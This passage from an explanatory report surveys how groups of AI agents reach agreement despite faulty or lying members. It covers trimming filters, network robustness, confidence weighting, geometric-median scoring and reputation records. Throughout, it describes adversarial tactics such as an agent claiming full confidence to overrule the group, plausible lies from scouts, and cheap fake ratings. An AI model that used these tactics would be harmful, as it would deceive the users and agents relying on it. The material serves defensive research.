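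No procedure of this kind can ensure that the agreed value is correct. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches (2022)*, which covers networks of controllers and sensors, points out that an agent can lie about its starting information and follow the rules from then on. The other agents cannot detect the lie because only the lying agent knows its real starting information.

### Trimming extreme values

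Agents that need to agree on a number can use a simpler method than the generals' procedure, which relays many messages. They repeatedly exchange their numbers, and each agent replaces its own with the average. But plain averaging fails if an agent never changes its number.

Suppose seven agents are estimating a quantity. Five honest agents start at 20, 22, 23, 24 and 25, and two Byzantine agents always report 50. The mean of all seven values is 30.6. If the honest agents adopt this mean and keep averaging, they move to 36.1, then to 40.1, and reach about 49 after ten rounds. The Byzantine agents can therefore control the result by repeating the same value.

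A trimming filter limits their influence. Each agent sorts the values it has received, drops the f lowest and the f highest, and averages the rest. Here f is the largest number of Byzantine agents that the designer expects. With f = 2, an agent drops 20, 22 and both 50s, which leaves

(23 + 24 + 25) / 3 = 24.

The filter has removed two honest values as well as the two false ones. But if at most f agents are Byzantine, every value it keeps lies within the range of the honest values. If a Byzantine agent's value survives, the filter has removed f values at least as high. At most f − 1 of these can come from the other Byzantine agents, so at least one is honest. By the same argument, at least one honest value is at least as low.

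Researchers call this family of methods mean-subsequence-reduced, or MSR. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyzes a version in which an agent always keeps its own value and drops up to f of the highest values above it and up to f of the lowest values below it. In the example, the agent at 20 drops only the two 50s, because no value is below its own, and moves to 22.8. The agent at 25 drops the two 50s along with 20 and 22, and moves to 24. The honest agents started between 20 and 25, and after one round they are all between 22.8 and 24.

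Byzantine agents can still influence which value within the honest range the group settles on. If the two Byzantine agents in the example report 20 instead of 50, the basic filter gives 21.7, and if they report 25, it gives 24. In a simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues, one misbehaving member could steer the others to any value within their initial range by holding that value. This does little harm when the honest values are close together, as with several thermometers in one room, but it matters more when they are spread widely, as with estimates of a fair price that run from €150 to €600.

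Proposals that contain several numbers cause a further problem. Suppose the honest agents propose to spend €390 on the flight and €300 on the hotel, or €300 and €390, or €350 and €340. Each proposal costs €690, within the user's limit of €700. Trimming the two prices separately keeps each between €300 and €390, but it still allows €390 for both, a total of €780. Other methods ensure that the result is a weighted average of the honest proposals, but they require more agents. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches*, an agent can be sure of finding such an average only if it has at least (f + 1)(d + 1) proposals, where d is how many numbers each contains. For two prices and two Byzantine agents, that means nine proposals. Written answers have no natural order, so they need a different kind of filter.

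### Groups with missing links

The seven agents in the example all heard from one another. When some links are missing, agents can pass messages along several routes and compare the copies. To tolerate B Byzantine agents this way, a network needs at least 2B + 1 separate routes between any two agents, so that routes without a Byzantine agent outnumber those with one. The agents must also know the layout of the whole network. The trimming filter doesn't require this knowledge because each agent uses only the values it receives directly, but the network must meet a stronger condition than having many separate routes.

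In *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) give the example of a network of eight agents in two teams of four. Each agent exchanges messages with everyone in its own team and with one partner in the other team, so four links join the teams. The network looks sturdy because an attacker would have to remove four agents to split it.

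Suppose f = 1, every agent in the first team starts at 20, and every agent in the second starts at 30. An agent in the first team receives 20 from each of its three teammates and 30 from its partner, and drops the 30 as the highest value. Its partner drops the 20 as the lowest. No agent ever changes its value, so the two teams never agree, even though all eight agents are honest.

A property called r-robustness prevents this deadlock. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty sets of agents with no members in common, at least one set contains an agent that hears from at least r agents outside its own set. In the example, each agent hears from only one agent outside its team, so the network is only 1-robust.

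LeBlanc and colleagues proved that their version of the filter brings the honest agents to agreement if the network is (2f + 1)-robust and no honest agent hears from more than f Byzantine ones. In either the set of agents with the highest values or the set with the lowest, some agent hears from at least 2f + 1 agents outside its set, of which at least f + 1 are honest. The filter removes at most f values from either end, so at least one honest value from outside the set remains and moves the agent's value toward the others. Any 3-robust network can therefore tolerate a single Byzantine agent. The two teams' network is only 1-robust, so it has no such guarantee.

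A network succeeds exactly when its honest agents, taken by themselves, form an (f + 1)-robust network, which can happen even if the whole network is not (2f + 1)-robust. A fully connected network of m agents has robustness m/2, rounded up, the highest possible for a network of that size. So if B of N agents are Byzantine, the N − B honest ones can form a (B + 1)-robust network only if N − B ≥ 2B + 1, or N ≥ 3B + 1, which is the generals' bound.

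Zhang and colleagues showed that checking whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete, so no fast general method is known for large networks. Building a robust network from the start is easier. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that an r-robust network stays r-robust when a new agent joins, as long as the new agent hears from at least r existing ones. For example, a designer can start with five fully connected agents, which form a 3-robust network, and keep adding agents that each hear from three existing ones.

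### Language-model agents left to agree

These guarantees apply to agents that carry out a procedure exactly. Berdoz and colleagues instead gave language-model agents a goal and let them decide how to reach it. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on one of the starting numbers. In every round, each agent announced a number with a short explanation, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another.

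In 600 runs without Byzantine agents, the groups reached valid agreement in only 41.6%, and most of the other runs timed out. A simple rule, such as everyone adopting the lowest starting number, would have succeeded every time. The choice of model mattered most, with groups running on Qwen3-14B succeeding in 67.4% of runs and those on the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success also fell with group size, from 46.6% for four agents to 33.3% for sixteen.

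Warning the agents about possible traitors lowered success even though there were none. The Qwen3-14B groups agreed in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it, and took about half as long without it. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that mentioning traitors is itself harmful. However, the prompt without the warning also told the agents that everyone was honest and that they should trust one another, so this reassurance may explain part of the gap.

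The researchers then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the rate of agreement. Groups with up to three met the 3B + 1 condition, and the Byzantine agents were weaker than the theorem allows because they had to send the same message to everyone. The Byzantine agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely steered the group to a bad number.

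The rules of the game may explain some of these time-outs. In a group of twelve with four Byzantine agents, a two-thirds vote to stop requires all eight honest agents to vote for it at the same time if the Byzantine agents refuse. The honest agents' instructions also in one place required every agent to propose the same number, which a single Byzantine agent can prevent forever, though elsewhere they required only the honest agents to match.

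Stronger models have done much better on an easier task. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, none of them faulty, to agree on either 0 or 1. Each agent could message only its neighbors in the network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in every run and the three Gemini 2.5 models in 99–100%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 69% and 67%. Choosing between two values is simpler than choosing among up to sixteen, and these agents did not have to vote on when to stop. Still, the results suggest that the Qwen groups' failures reflect the limits of small models more than those of language models in general.

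### Adding the filter to language-model agents

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* tested whether trimming helps agents that struggle to agree without it. Fifteen honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. They saw the numbers from the previous round but no explanations, and were instructed to move toward the bulk of the proposals. The Byzantine agents tried to split the group, some by proposing numbers near 50 and others by proposing low ones.

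With fifteen honest agents, the 3B + 1 condition allows up to seven Byzantine ones, for a total of 22, but the groups began to fail with far fewer. With six Byzantine agents, no group agreed, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The researchers then removed the f lowest and f highest numbers from the list before each agent saw it, where f was the true number of Byzantine agents. The language model still chose the next number. With this filter, the groups agreed in about 100% of runs.

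The failures without the filter are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some procedure succeeds when N ≥ 3B + 1. A small language model that moves toward its estimate of where most proposals lie follows a different, less reliable procedure.

The filter's continued success with more than seven Byzantine agents is also consistent with the bound. Beyond the bound, every procedure fails against some Byzantine strategy, but these agents did not know about the filter and kept proposing the extreme numbers that it removes. They also sent the same number to everyone. For that weaker misbehavior, LeBlanc and colleagues' conditions imply that a fully connected group using their filter and averaging exactly needs only N ≥ 2B + 1, so fifteen honest agents could withstand up to fourteen that misbehave this way.

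The filter worked even when f was higher than the number of Byzantine agents, which is useful because a designer rarely knows that number. With f fixed at 6, groups with zero, two or four Byzantine agents agreed in all runs, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of runs without the filter. The filter therefore helped even when there were no Byzantine agents and it discarded only honest numbers. With f = 6 and fifteen agents, each agent saw only two or three numbers from the middle of the list, so part of the filter's benefit seems to come from giving the model a much easier choice.

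In a second test, some links between agents were missing. The researchers checked every relevant way of dividing the network and confirmed that it met the theoretical condition for up to four Byzantine agents. Within that limit, the agents usually agreed without the filter, so adding it helped little. The researchers attribute this to the network being dense enough for the honest majority to prevail unaided. Density can't be the whole reason, because a fully connected group is even denser and its agents needed the filter badly. Agents with fewer neighbors also read fewer numbers in each round, which may have helped a small model.

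None of the Byzantine agents in these tests tried to stay inside the honest range, where the filter cannot tell them from honest agents. In the earlier example with seven agents, two Byzantine agents could report 20 to some members and 25 to others, who would then arrive at 21.7 and 24 respectively. This gap would still close over further rounds if the honest agents averaged exactly, but nobody has shown that it would if a language model chose each number. Where the group needs only a number, a designer can remove this doubt by having ordinary code do both the trimming and the averaging, with the model supplying only the starting value.

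The measurements are also imprecise, because the main results rest on 30 trials per setting and the others on 10. Using a standard 95% interval, ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%, and three in ten with a rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. With two Byzantine agents and no filter, groups agreed in 40% of 10-round runs, 70% of 20-round runs and 20% of 30-round runs, but these differences are probably due to chance.

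The success rates are not comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues either, because the two papers define valid consensus differently. Berdoz and colleagues require the agreed number to be one that an honest agent started with. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* requires only that all honest agents hold the same number at the end, so a group that the Byzantine agents had dragged to 50 would count as a success. LeBlanc and colleagues' definition falls between these two and accepts any value within the honest agents' initial range. For honest agents that start at 20, 22, 23, 24 and 25, the definitions classify the outcomes as follows:

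| Honest agents' final numbers | Berdoz and colleagues | LeBlanc and colleagues | *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| All 21 | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| All 50 | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| Some 22, some 24 | Invalid, or no agreement if time runs out | No agreement | Invalid |

### Sharing reasons as well as numbers

Both experiments used small models and asked them to agree on a number with no meaning. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, tested six recent models, from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, on a decision with a correct answer. Four agents had to work out how many workers a business would need in each of three roles. They all had the same brief, and each also had one private fact about the following week. Gao counted a group as agreeing if, after ten rounds, its members' numbers for every role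 were within one worker of each other.

When the agents could read one another's explanations, 92.9% of the 240 groups agreed, and nearly all of those were close to the correct answer. When they saw only the numbers, 8.8% agreed. None agreed when a fixed sentence containing no facts was added to the numbers. Gao never asked the agents to agree and told them that the group's decision would be the median of their numbers. An agent that couldn't see why the others differed had little reason to change its estimate, so the 8.8% figure doesn't show that these models can't agree when asked to.

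Explanations were less effective when the facts were harder to combine. In a second task, six agents had to notice that two of their facts described the same contract in different units and that another contract had been cancelled. Only 41.7% of groups agreed, and in 30% of runs the group's median answer was accurate but its members still held different numbers. Groups running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached accurate agreement in all 40 runs, while those running on GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5.

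Explanations also helped groups cope with the loss of a member. When one agent left without notice, 41 of 48 groups still reached accurate agreement if that agent had explained its numbers, compared with 20 of 48 if it had shared only the numbers. Among groups that lost no members, 43 of 48 reached accurate agreement. Gao ran each combination of model, condition and problem only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

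The staffing task also shows where trimming can do harm. For some roles, every private fact changed the demand in the same direction, so the correct number lay outside the range of the agents' first estimates. Suppose the brief implies 10 workers, each of four facts adds two more, and each agent knows only one fact. Every agent starts at 12, but the correct answer is 18. A trimming filter would hold the group at 12 by discarding the answer of the first agent to read the others' explanations and add up the facts.

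## Deciding which agents to believe

The trimming filter works only on values that can be ordered, and written answers can't be. If one agent writes that a late cancellation is free and another writes that it costs the price of the first night, a third agent has no extremes to discard and needs another way to decide how much weight to give each answer. The agent that wrote the answer, separate judges, or the agent that receives it can set that weight.

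### Confidence reported by the sender

The least demanding approach is to ask each agent how sure it is. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called CP-WBFT. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then adopts the answer of a neighbor that is more confident than itself. The group then selects the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

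Suppose six agents answer that the cancellation is free, with confidences between 0.80 and 0.95, and a seventh answers that it costs one night, with a confidence of 1. If all seven can message one another, the other six switch to the seventh agent's answer. Even if they did not switch, that answer would still win because its average confidence of 1 is higher than theirs. An agent that lies about its confidence can therefore overrule the rest of the group.

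The "Byzantine" agents in Zheng and colleagues' experiments were weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside GPT-4o mini, so the experiments did not test such a lie. For each task, the researchers picked ten questions that separated the strong model from the weak one. With six weak agents and one strong one, all linked to one another, average accuracy rose from 70% to 90% on arithmetic, but only from 25.7% to 30% on questions that sound dangerous but mostly are not. On those same questions, accuracy fell from 17.1% to 4.3% when the agents were linked in a star with a weak agent at the center.

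A second version of the method reads confidence from the model's internal activations. A small classifier learns from answers marked right or wrong, then predicts whether a new answer is correct. Its predictions were right 84–95% of the time. In fully connected groups of seven agents, this version raised the number of correct agents from one to seven on both tasks. Activations are harder to fake than a stated confidence level, but someone trustworthy has to read every agent's activations, which is unlikely when the agents belong to different companies.

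### Scores pooled from separate judges

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system that uses different agents to answer a question and to judge the answers. Worker agents answer the question separately. Evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or strays from the question. The evaluators share their scores, combine them and choose the answer with the highest combined score.

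Since an evaluator can also be Byzantine, the system pools the scores with a geometric median. If v₁ to vₙ are the evaluators' lists of scores for one answer, the geometric median is the point z that minimizes

‖z − v₁‖ + ‖z − v₂‖ + … + ‖z − vₙ‖,

the sum of the distances from z to all the lists. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. With several, it resembles a ring that n ropes pull with equal force, each toward one evaluator's scores. An evaluator that gives absurd scores pulls from further away but no harder. In an ordinary average, the pull grows with distance, so one extreme evaluator can move the result a long way. A dishonest minority cannot drag the geometric median arbitrarily far from the honest scores.

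In one example, eight honest evaluators and one Byzantine evaluator scored ten answers, one of which came from a Byzantine worker. The Byzantine evaluator gave that answer 100 and the other nine 0. A correct answer won with a pooled score of 88.2, and the Byzantine worker's answer received 28.5. Jo and Park then added more Byzantine evaluators. The system still chose an honest worker's answer with six Byzantine evaluators, but not with seven.

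If their published scores had been combined with a plain average, the Byzantine worker's wrong answer would have won with six Byzantine evaluators, scoring 55.8 against 50.7 for the best honest answer. With five, the honest answer would still have won. In this example, the geometric median protected the group against just one more Byzantine evaluator than averaging would have.

Mistakes by the honest evaluators were harder to remove. An incorrect answer ranked fourth with a pooled score of 83.0, ahead of two correct answers that scored 80.4 and 55.6. One honest evaluator gave the lower-scoring correct answer 19 points out of 100, and another gave it 100. The geometric median limits the influence of a few bad evaluators, but it can't correct an error that most of them share.

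On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs scored 71%, compared with 64% and 50% for two schemes in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. The researchers estimated the two lower figures by assuming the leader would propose an answer about a third or halfway down the ranking. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the top-ranked answer is better than a middling one.

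### Scores assigned by the receiver

A group without trusted judges can have every agent do its own judging. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, call their version Self-Anchored Consensus. It works as follows:

1. **Answer.** Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. **Exchange.** Each agent sends its answer to its neighbors.
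3. **Score.** Each agent solves the problem again, compares the answers it received with its own reasoning and scores them. It ignores any confidence that the senders claim.
4. **Discard.** Among the neighbors it scored below itself, the agent discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. **Refine.** The agent reads the remaining answers with their scores, then revises its own answer or keeps it.

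The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for T rounds. As before, F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbors that the designer expects. Suppose F = 2 and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbors' answers 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. It discards the answers scored 0.3 and 0.1. If it had scored its own answer 0.2, it would discard only the answer scored 0.1. Unlike the trimming filter for numbers, this filter removes only low values, because a high score from the agent's own check is no reason to distrust an answer.

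The method is expensive. A group of n agents needs

n(1 + 2T)

calls to a language model: one per agent for the first answer, then one to score and one to refine in each round. Seven agents and six rounds need 7 × 13 = 91 calls, whereas seven separate answers and a vote need only 7. The formula assumes that an agent scores all the answers it receives in a single call. The paper's sample prompt scores one answer at a time, and a fully connected group that used it that way would need 350 calls, including those for self-scoring.

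Lee and colleagues compared the method with CP-WBFT in groups of seven agents, of which four were strong, two weak and one adversarial. The adversarial agent sent answers to unrelated questions and, under CP-WBFT, claimed a confidence of 1. The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after they communicated, with every agent linked to every other.

| Test | Strong and weak models | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
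|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| 500 mathematics problems | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |

These averages include the adversarial agent, so a group whose other six members were always right would score only about 86%. On the commonsense questions, a majority vote of those six was correct on 5 of 30 questions after CP-WBFT and on 25 of 30 after Self-Anchored Consensus. The 95% intervals are roughly 7–34% and 66–93%, so 30 questions are enough to establish the gap. A change of several points either way could still have gone unnoticed, so the results don't show that accuracy held steady.

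On the 500 mathematics problems, the discussion raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% and the strong agents' from 68% to 72%. But discussion can lower accuracy when the strong agents already have the right answers. In another test, four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem in a mathematics competition before they communicated with three adversarial agents. Afterwards, their accuracy was 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% with CP-WBFT. A majority vote before the discussion would have been right every time, because four of the seven agents already had the correct answer.

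The adversarial agents were also easy to catch, because an answer to a different question is obviously wrong. Lee and colleagues did not test plausible lies, such as the false code comments in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

Their method guarantees that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gave to any reliable agent's answer, provided that no agent has more than F Byzantine neighbors and the network is (F + 1)-robust. The reasoning is similar to that behind the trimming filter. Suppose an agent discards its F lowest-scoring neighbors and still keeps a Byzantine answer that it scored below all the reliable ones. The F discarded neighbors must then be Byzantine too, which gives the agent more than F Byzantine neighbors and contradicts the assumption.

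This guarantee concerns only the scores, which can be wrong. Suppose an agent misreads "03/04" as 4 March when the user meant 3 April. It gives a score of 0.9 to its own answer and to those of two neighbors that made the same mistake, and 0.2 to those of four neighbors that read the date correctly. With F = 3, it discards three of the four correct answers. Every answer it keeps scores at least 0.2, as the guarantee requires, but the agent sees two wrong answers marked as reliable and one correct answer marked as doubtful. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can remain stuck in an error this way.

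### The lying scout and the lone dissenter

An agent can check another agent's calculation by redoing it, but it can't redo another agent's observation. If a flight agent reports a delay, a hotel agent may have no way to look it up and must decide whether to trust the report. Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) show that agents can make both kinds of mistake, trusting a sender they should doubt or doubting one they should trust.

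In one experiment, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could have found out by comparing them. If one scout reports that the coast road is clear and another reports that it is blocked, either could be lying. If a third scout also contradicts the first, and only one of the four lies, the first must be the liar.

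The listeners' accuracy fell as the scout lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Claude Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%. Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules. The first averages every report, and the second ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule.

The other experiment used what psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups of four agents chose between two options in situations such as hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option. Sharing the facts that only individual agents knew would have shown that the other option was better. In the travel service, for example, all the agents might know that a guesthouse is cheaper, closer to the church and better reviewed than a chain hotel. Only one agent knows that its reception closes at 22:00, and only one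 other knows that the flight lands at 23:40. The group has to notice that these two facts together rule out the guesthouse.

Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 runs, while groups running on the other Claude models did so in only 17–36%. Random choice would have been right 50% of the time, so the shared facts misled most groups. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses the same comparison to separate failures of communication from failures of reasoning. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups discussed shared information much more than unique information, and found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had the full facts.

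Making agents more suspicious of everyone would help in the scout experiment but could make the hidden-profile groups worse. In both, one agent makes a claim that the others cannot confirm, and it may be either a lie or the decisive fact. Suppose the shared facts make the guesthouse four times as likely as the hotel to be the right choice, and one agent then reports that the user will be unable to check in there. An honest agent would make this report in 80% of the cases where the hotel is the right choice and 4% of those where it isn't. A liar would make it 80% of the time in either case. If the listener thinks the sender is honest with probability t, the report multiplies the odds in favor of the hotel by

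0.8 / (0.04t + 0.8(1 − t)).

At t = 0.95, this is about 10, which outweighs the odds of four to one, so the listener switches to the hotel. At t = 0.7, it is about 3, and the listener stays with the guesthouse. The decision changes at about t = 0.79. A listener that trusts every sender less than this is safe from a lone liar, but it also ignores a lone agent with the fact that matters. If it trusts every sender more than this, it acts on what either one says. To avoid both errors, it needs a different t for each sender.

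Anthropic makes the same argument but did not test it by varying how suspicious the agents were. Berdoz and colleagues found that warnings about traitors made honest groups agree less often, which is consistent with this argument. An instruction like Huang and colleagues' Challenger, which lets every agent question what it hears, might cause the same problem in a hidden-profile task. Agents may also never mention their private facts, and requiring everyone to share what they know before voting would probably help with that more than any change in trust. The two abilities do not have to conflict, since Mythos 5 did best in both experiments.

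### Learning from track records

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can use experience to decide which agents to trust. A model saw four other agents' answers to an exam question, along with their answers to five earlier questions. One agent was always right, and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. The earlier answers were not marked right or wrong, so the model had to work that out itself.

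In preliminary tests, small models given everything at once mostly ignored the records, so the researchers split the task into two steps. The model first reads only the records and describes how reliable each agent has been. It then reads this description, the current question and the answers to that question. The larger models identified the reliable agent 85–100% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 84.4% without the records to 96.7% with them.

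The records became harmful when the researchers made the reliable agent wrong on the final question and had a previously unreliable one answer correctly. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell to 46.7%. GPT-5-mini's fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, apparently because it relied more on its own judgment. However, the records had also raised its accuracy by only about one point. An attacker could exploit this trust by answering honestly until a large payment is at stake.

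Track records also made it harder to reject an answer when all four agents were wrong. On graduate-level science questions where this happened, Gemini 3 Flash answered 72.5% correctly without the records, but only 47.5% with them. When the model worked out its own answer first and then saw it alongside the others, the figure rose to 55%. Each of these tests used only 40 or 90 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

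A record that forgets old results can adapt when an agent changes. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep a separate record for each agent and let it vary with the type of task. For a single type, the record m changes after each answer according to

m ← γm + ηc,

where c is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, γ sets how slowly the record fades, and η sets the weight of a new result. If γ = 0.9, an agent with a long perfect record can give six wrong answers in a row before the seventh turns its record negative. If γ = 0.5, two are enough. But forgetting faster also makes the record noisier. By the researchers' formula, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the ratio of signal to noise by about 60%. No setting both responds quickly to a betrayal and overlooks an honest agent's occasional mistakes.

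Weighting three agents' votes by their records was slightly more accurate than an ordinary majority vote, at about 61% compared with 59.1% across six benchmarks. The records helped more when a different agent became the reliable one and most of the recent evidence reflected this change. In that case, they raised the accuracy of all five coordinating models by 3 to 25 percentage points. When the evidence was split evenly between the old agent and the new one, they lowered the accuracy of four of the five models by 2 to 4 points.

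Feng and colleagues update the records with the correct answer after each decision, and accuracy fell when fewer correct answers were available. A travel service can learn when a flight landed, but it may never learn whether a different hotel would have been better. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) instead has a stronger language model score the team's answers and adjusts each agent's credibility according to its contribution, so the records are only as reliable as that model's scores. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) proposes using records to restrict agents that repeatedly send untrustworthy messages, or to show a human developer which agents need repair.

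Reputation can also give agents a reason to behave well. An agent that exploits a partner gains once but may lose future partners. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) reports that cooperation was prevented from collapsing when simulated agents updated one another's reputations after each encounter and chose whom to stay connected to. The incentive works only if an agent cannot easily replace a bad reputation with a new one.

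### Reputation among strangers

An agent dealing with a partner for the first time has no record of its own to consult, so it needs other agents' ratings. ERC-8004, a public system for sharing these ratings, has run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and others can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the system's use on three blockchains until mid-May. It found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings, but only 3–15% of the agents had a valid registration file that listed at least one working service.

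The rules forbid owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from a second account. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as likely participants in coordinated campaigns. Removing these reviewers' ratings left 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no ratings. According to *AgentValve* (2026), the analysis looked for accounts first funded by the same source. Some of the flagged accounts could therefore be innocent, for example if a platform had opened and funded them for its customers.

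Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing average ratings with medians or trimmed means and accepting ratings only from verified customers. A median protects against a minority of false ratings, but most reviewers on each of the three blockchains were under suspicion. The limits from consensus theory have the same weakness because they are based on the number of faulty agents, so they offer little protection if one person can register thousands. Verifying customers makes fake ratings more expensive, but an owner who hires its own agent through a second account gets most of the money back.

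Faking a reputation currently costs very little, with a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. *AgentValve* reports that a single top rating can lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90, and that the score doesn't limit how much a buyer might then pay. If a travel service sends €700 to any hotel agent rated above 90, an attacker can profit by spending a few cents on a fake rating.

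## Redundant copies and the failures they share

A travel service that can't tell which agent to trust can put the same question to several and take the majority answer. Suppose five agents each read a guesthouse's terms and report whether cancellation is free. Each errs 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only when at least three agents err, which has probability

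10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

The 10 is the number of sets of three agents that could be wrong, and the 5 is the number of sets of four. The majority is therefore wrong 0.86% of the time, less than a tenth as often as any one agent.

Now suppose that half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause, such as a misleading sentence in the terms, which makes all five wrong together on 5% of requests. On the other 95%, each agent errs independently about 5.3% of the time, so its overall error rate is still 10%. The majority's error rate rises to

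0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.051,

or 5.1%, six times as high as before. More agents would remove the independent errors, but the rate would never fall below 5%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this result. As a group grows, its majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a shared cause makes each agent more likely to be wrong than right. A cause that only raises each agent's error rate from 10% to 40% sets no such limit, though the group then needs many more votes to be reliable.

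### The Six Sigma Agent

In *The Six Sigma Agent* (January 2026), Patel, Surendira and colleagues at the company Lyzr proposed a system built on the more favorable calculation. They named it after a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system breaks a job, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into small steps that each have one right answer. Five agents then do each step separately, preferably on different models.

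An embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, groups equivalent answers, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as votes for one answer. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise the system adds up to four more agents at a time, to a maximum of thirteen.

Patel and colleagues report results for financial documents, customer support tickets and contracts. With agents that each err on 5% of steps, they report that five votes lower the error rate to 0.11% and up to thirteen votes lower it to 3.4 per million. But the appendix calculates these figures from the formula for independent errors instead of counting failures. For thirteen agents, the formula gives about 1.0 per million, and 3.4 is the standard's limit.

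The published voting rule would not achieve either figure. On a yes-or-no question, five votes always give one side at least 60%, so the system never requests more votes. Even if errors were independent, the system would be wrong about 1,160 times per million. The paper's examples describe extra votes after splits of 3–2 and 4–1, but the rule does not require them.

Shared errors make a much larger difference. Correlation measures how far two agents err on the same questions, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. If each agent errs with probability p, the correlation is ρ and an independent vote would err with probability P, Patel and colleagues put the group's error rate at no more than

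(1 − ρ)P + ρp.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.08 between different model families. With p = 5%, the second term of its formula alone comes to 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. Under this formula, eleven agents miss the standard even when the correlation is zero, although the paper says they could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. The formula guarantees the standard for thirteen agents only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

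Patel and colleagues also argue that 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f faulty ones, fewer than the 3f + 1 needed for Byzantine faults, because a language model's errors resemble crashes. But a mistaken agent still votes, unlike a crashed one, which sends nothing. If agents only crashed and a reliable program collected their answers, f + 1 agents would be enough, because at least one would still be running and answer correctly. Outvoting f wrong answers takes f + 1 right ones, for a total of 2f + 1 agents.

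The number 2f + 1 is therefore right for this design, but for a different reason. Every agent sends its vote to a single trusted counter. If the agents had to collect the votes themselves, a faulty one could report different votes to different agents, and the larger number would apply. The counter in the Six Sigma Agent also relies on models that can err. If the embedding model puts "free until 3 April" and "free until 4 April" in the same group, a single language model decides between them. Having 2f + 1 agents also does not protect against a shared cause that makes more than f of them wrong.

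### How often models fail together

Measurements of working models mostly show much higher correlations than 0.08. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that n correlated ones are worth:

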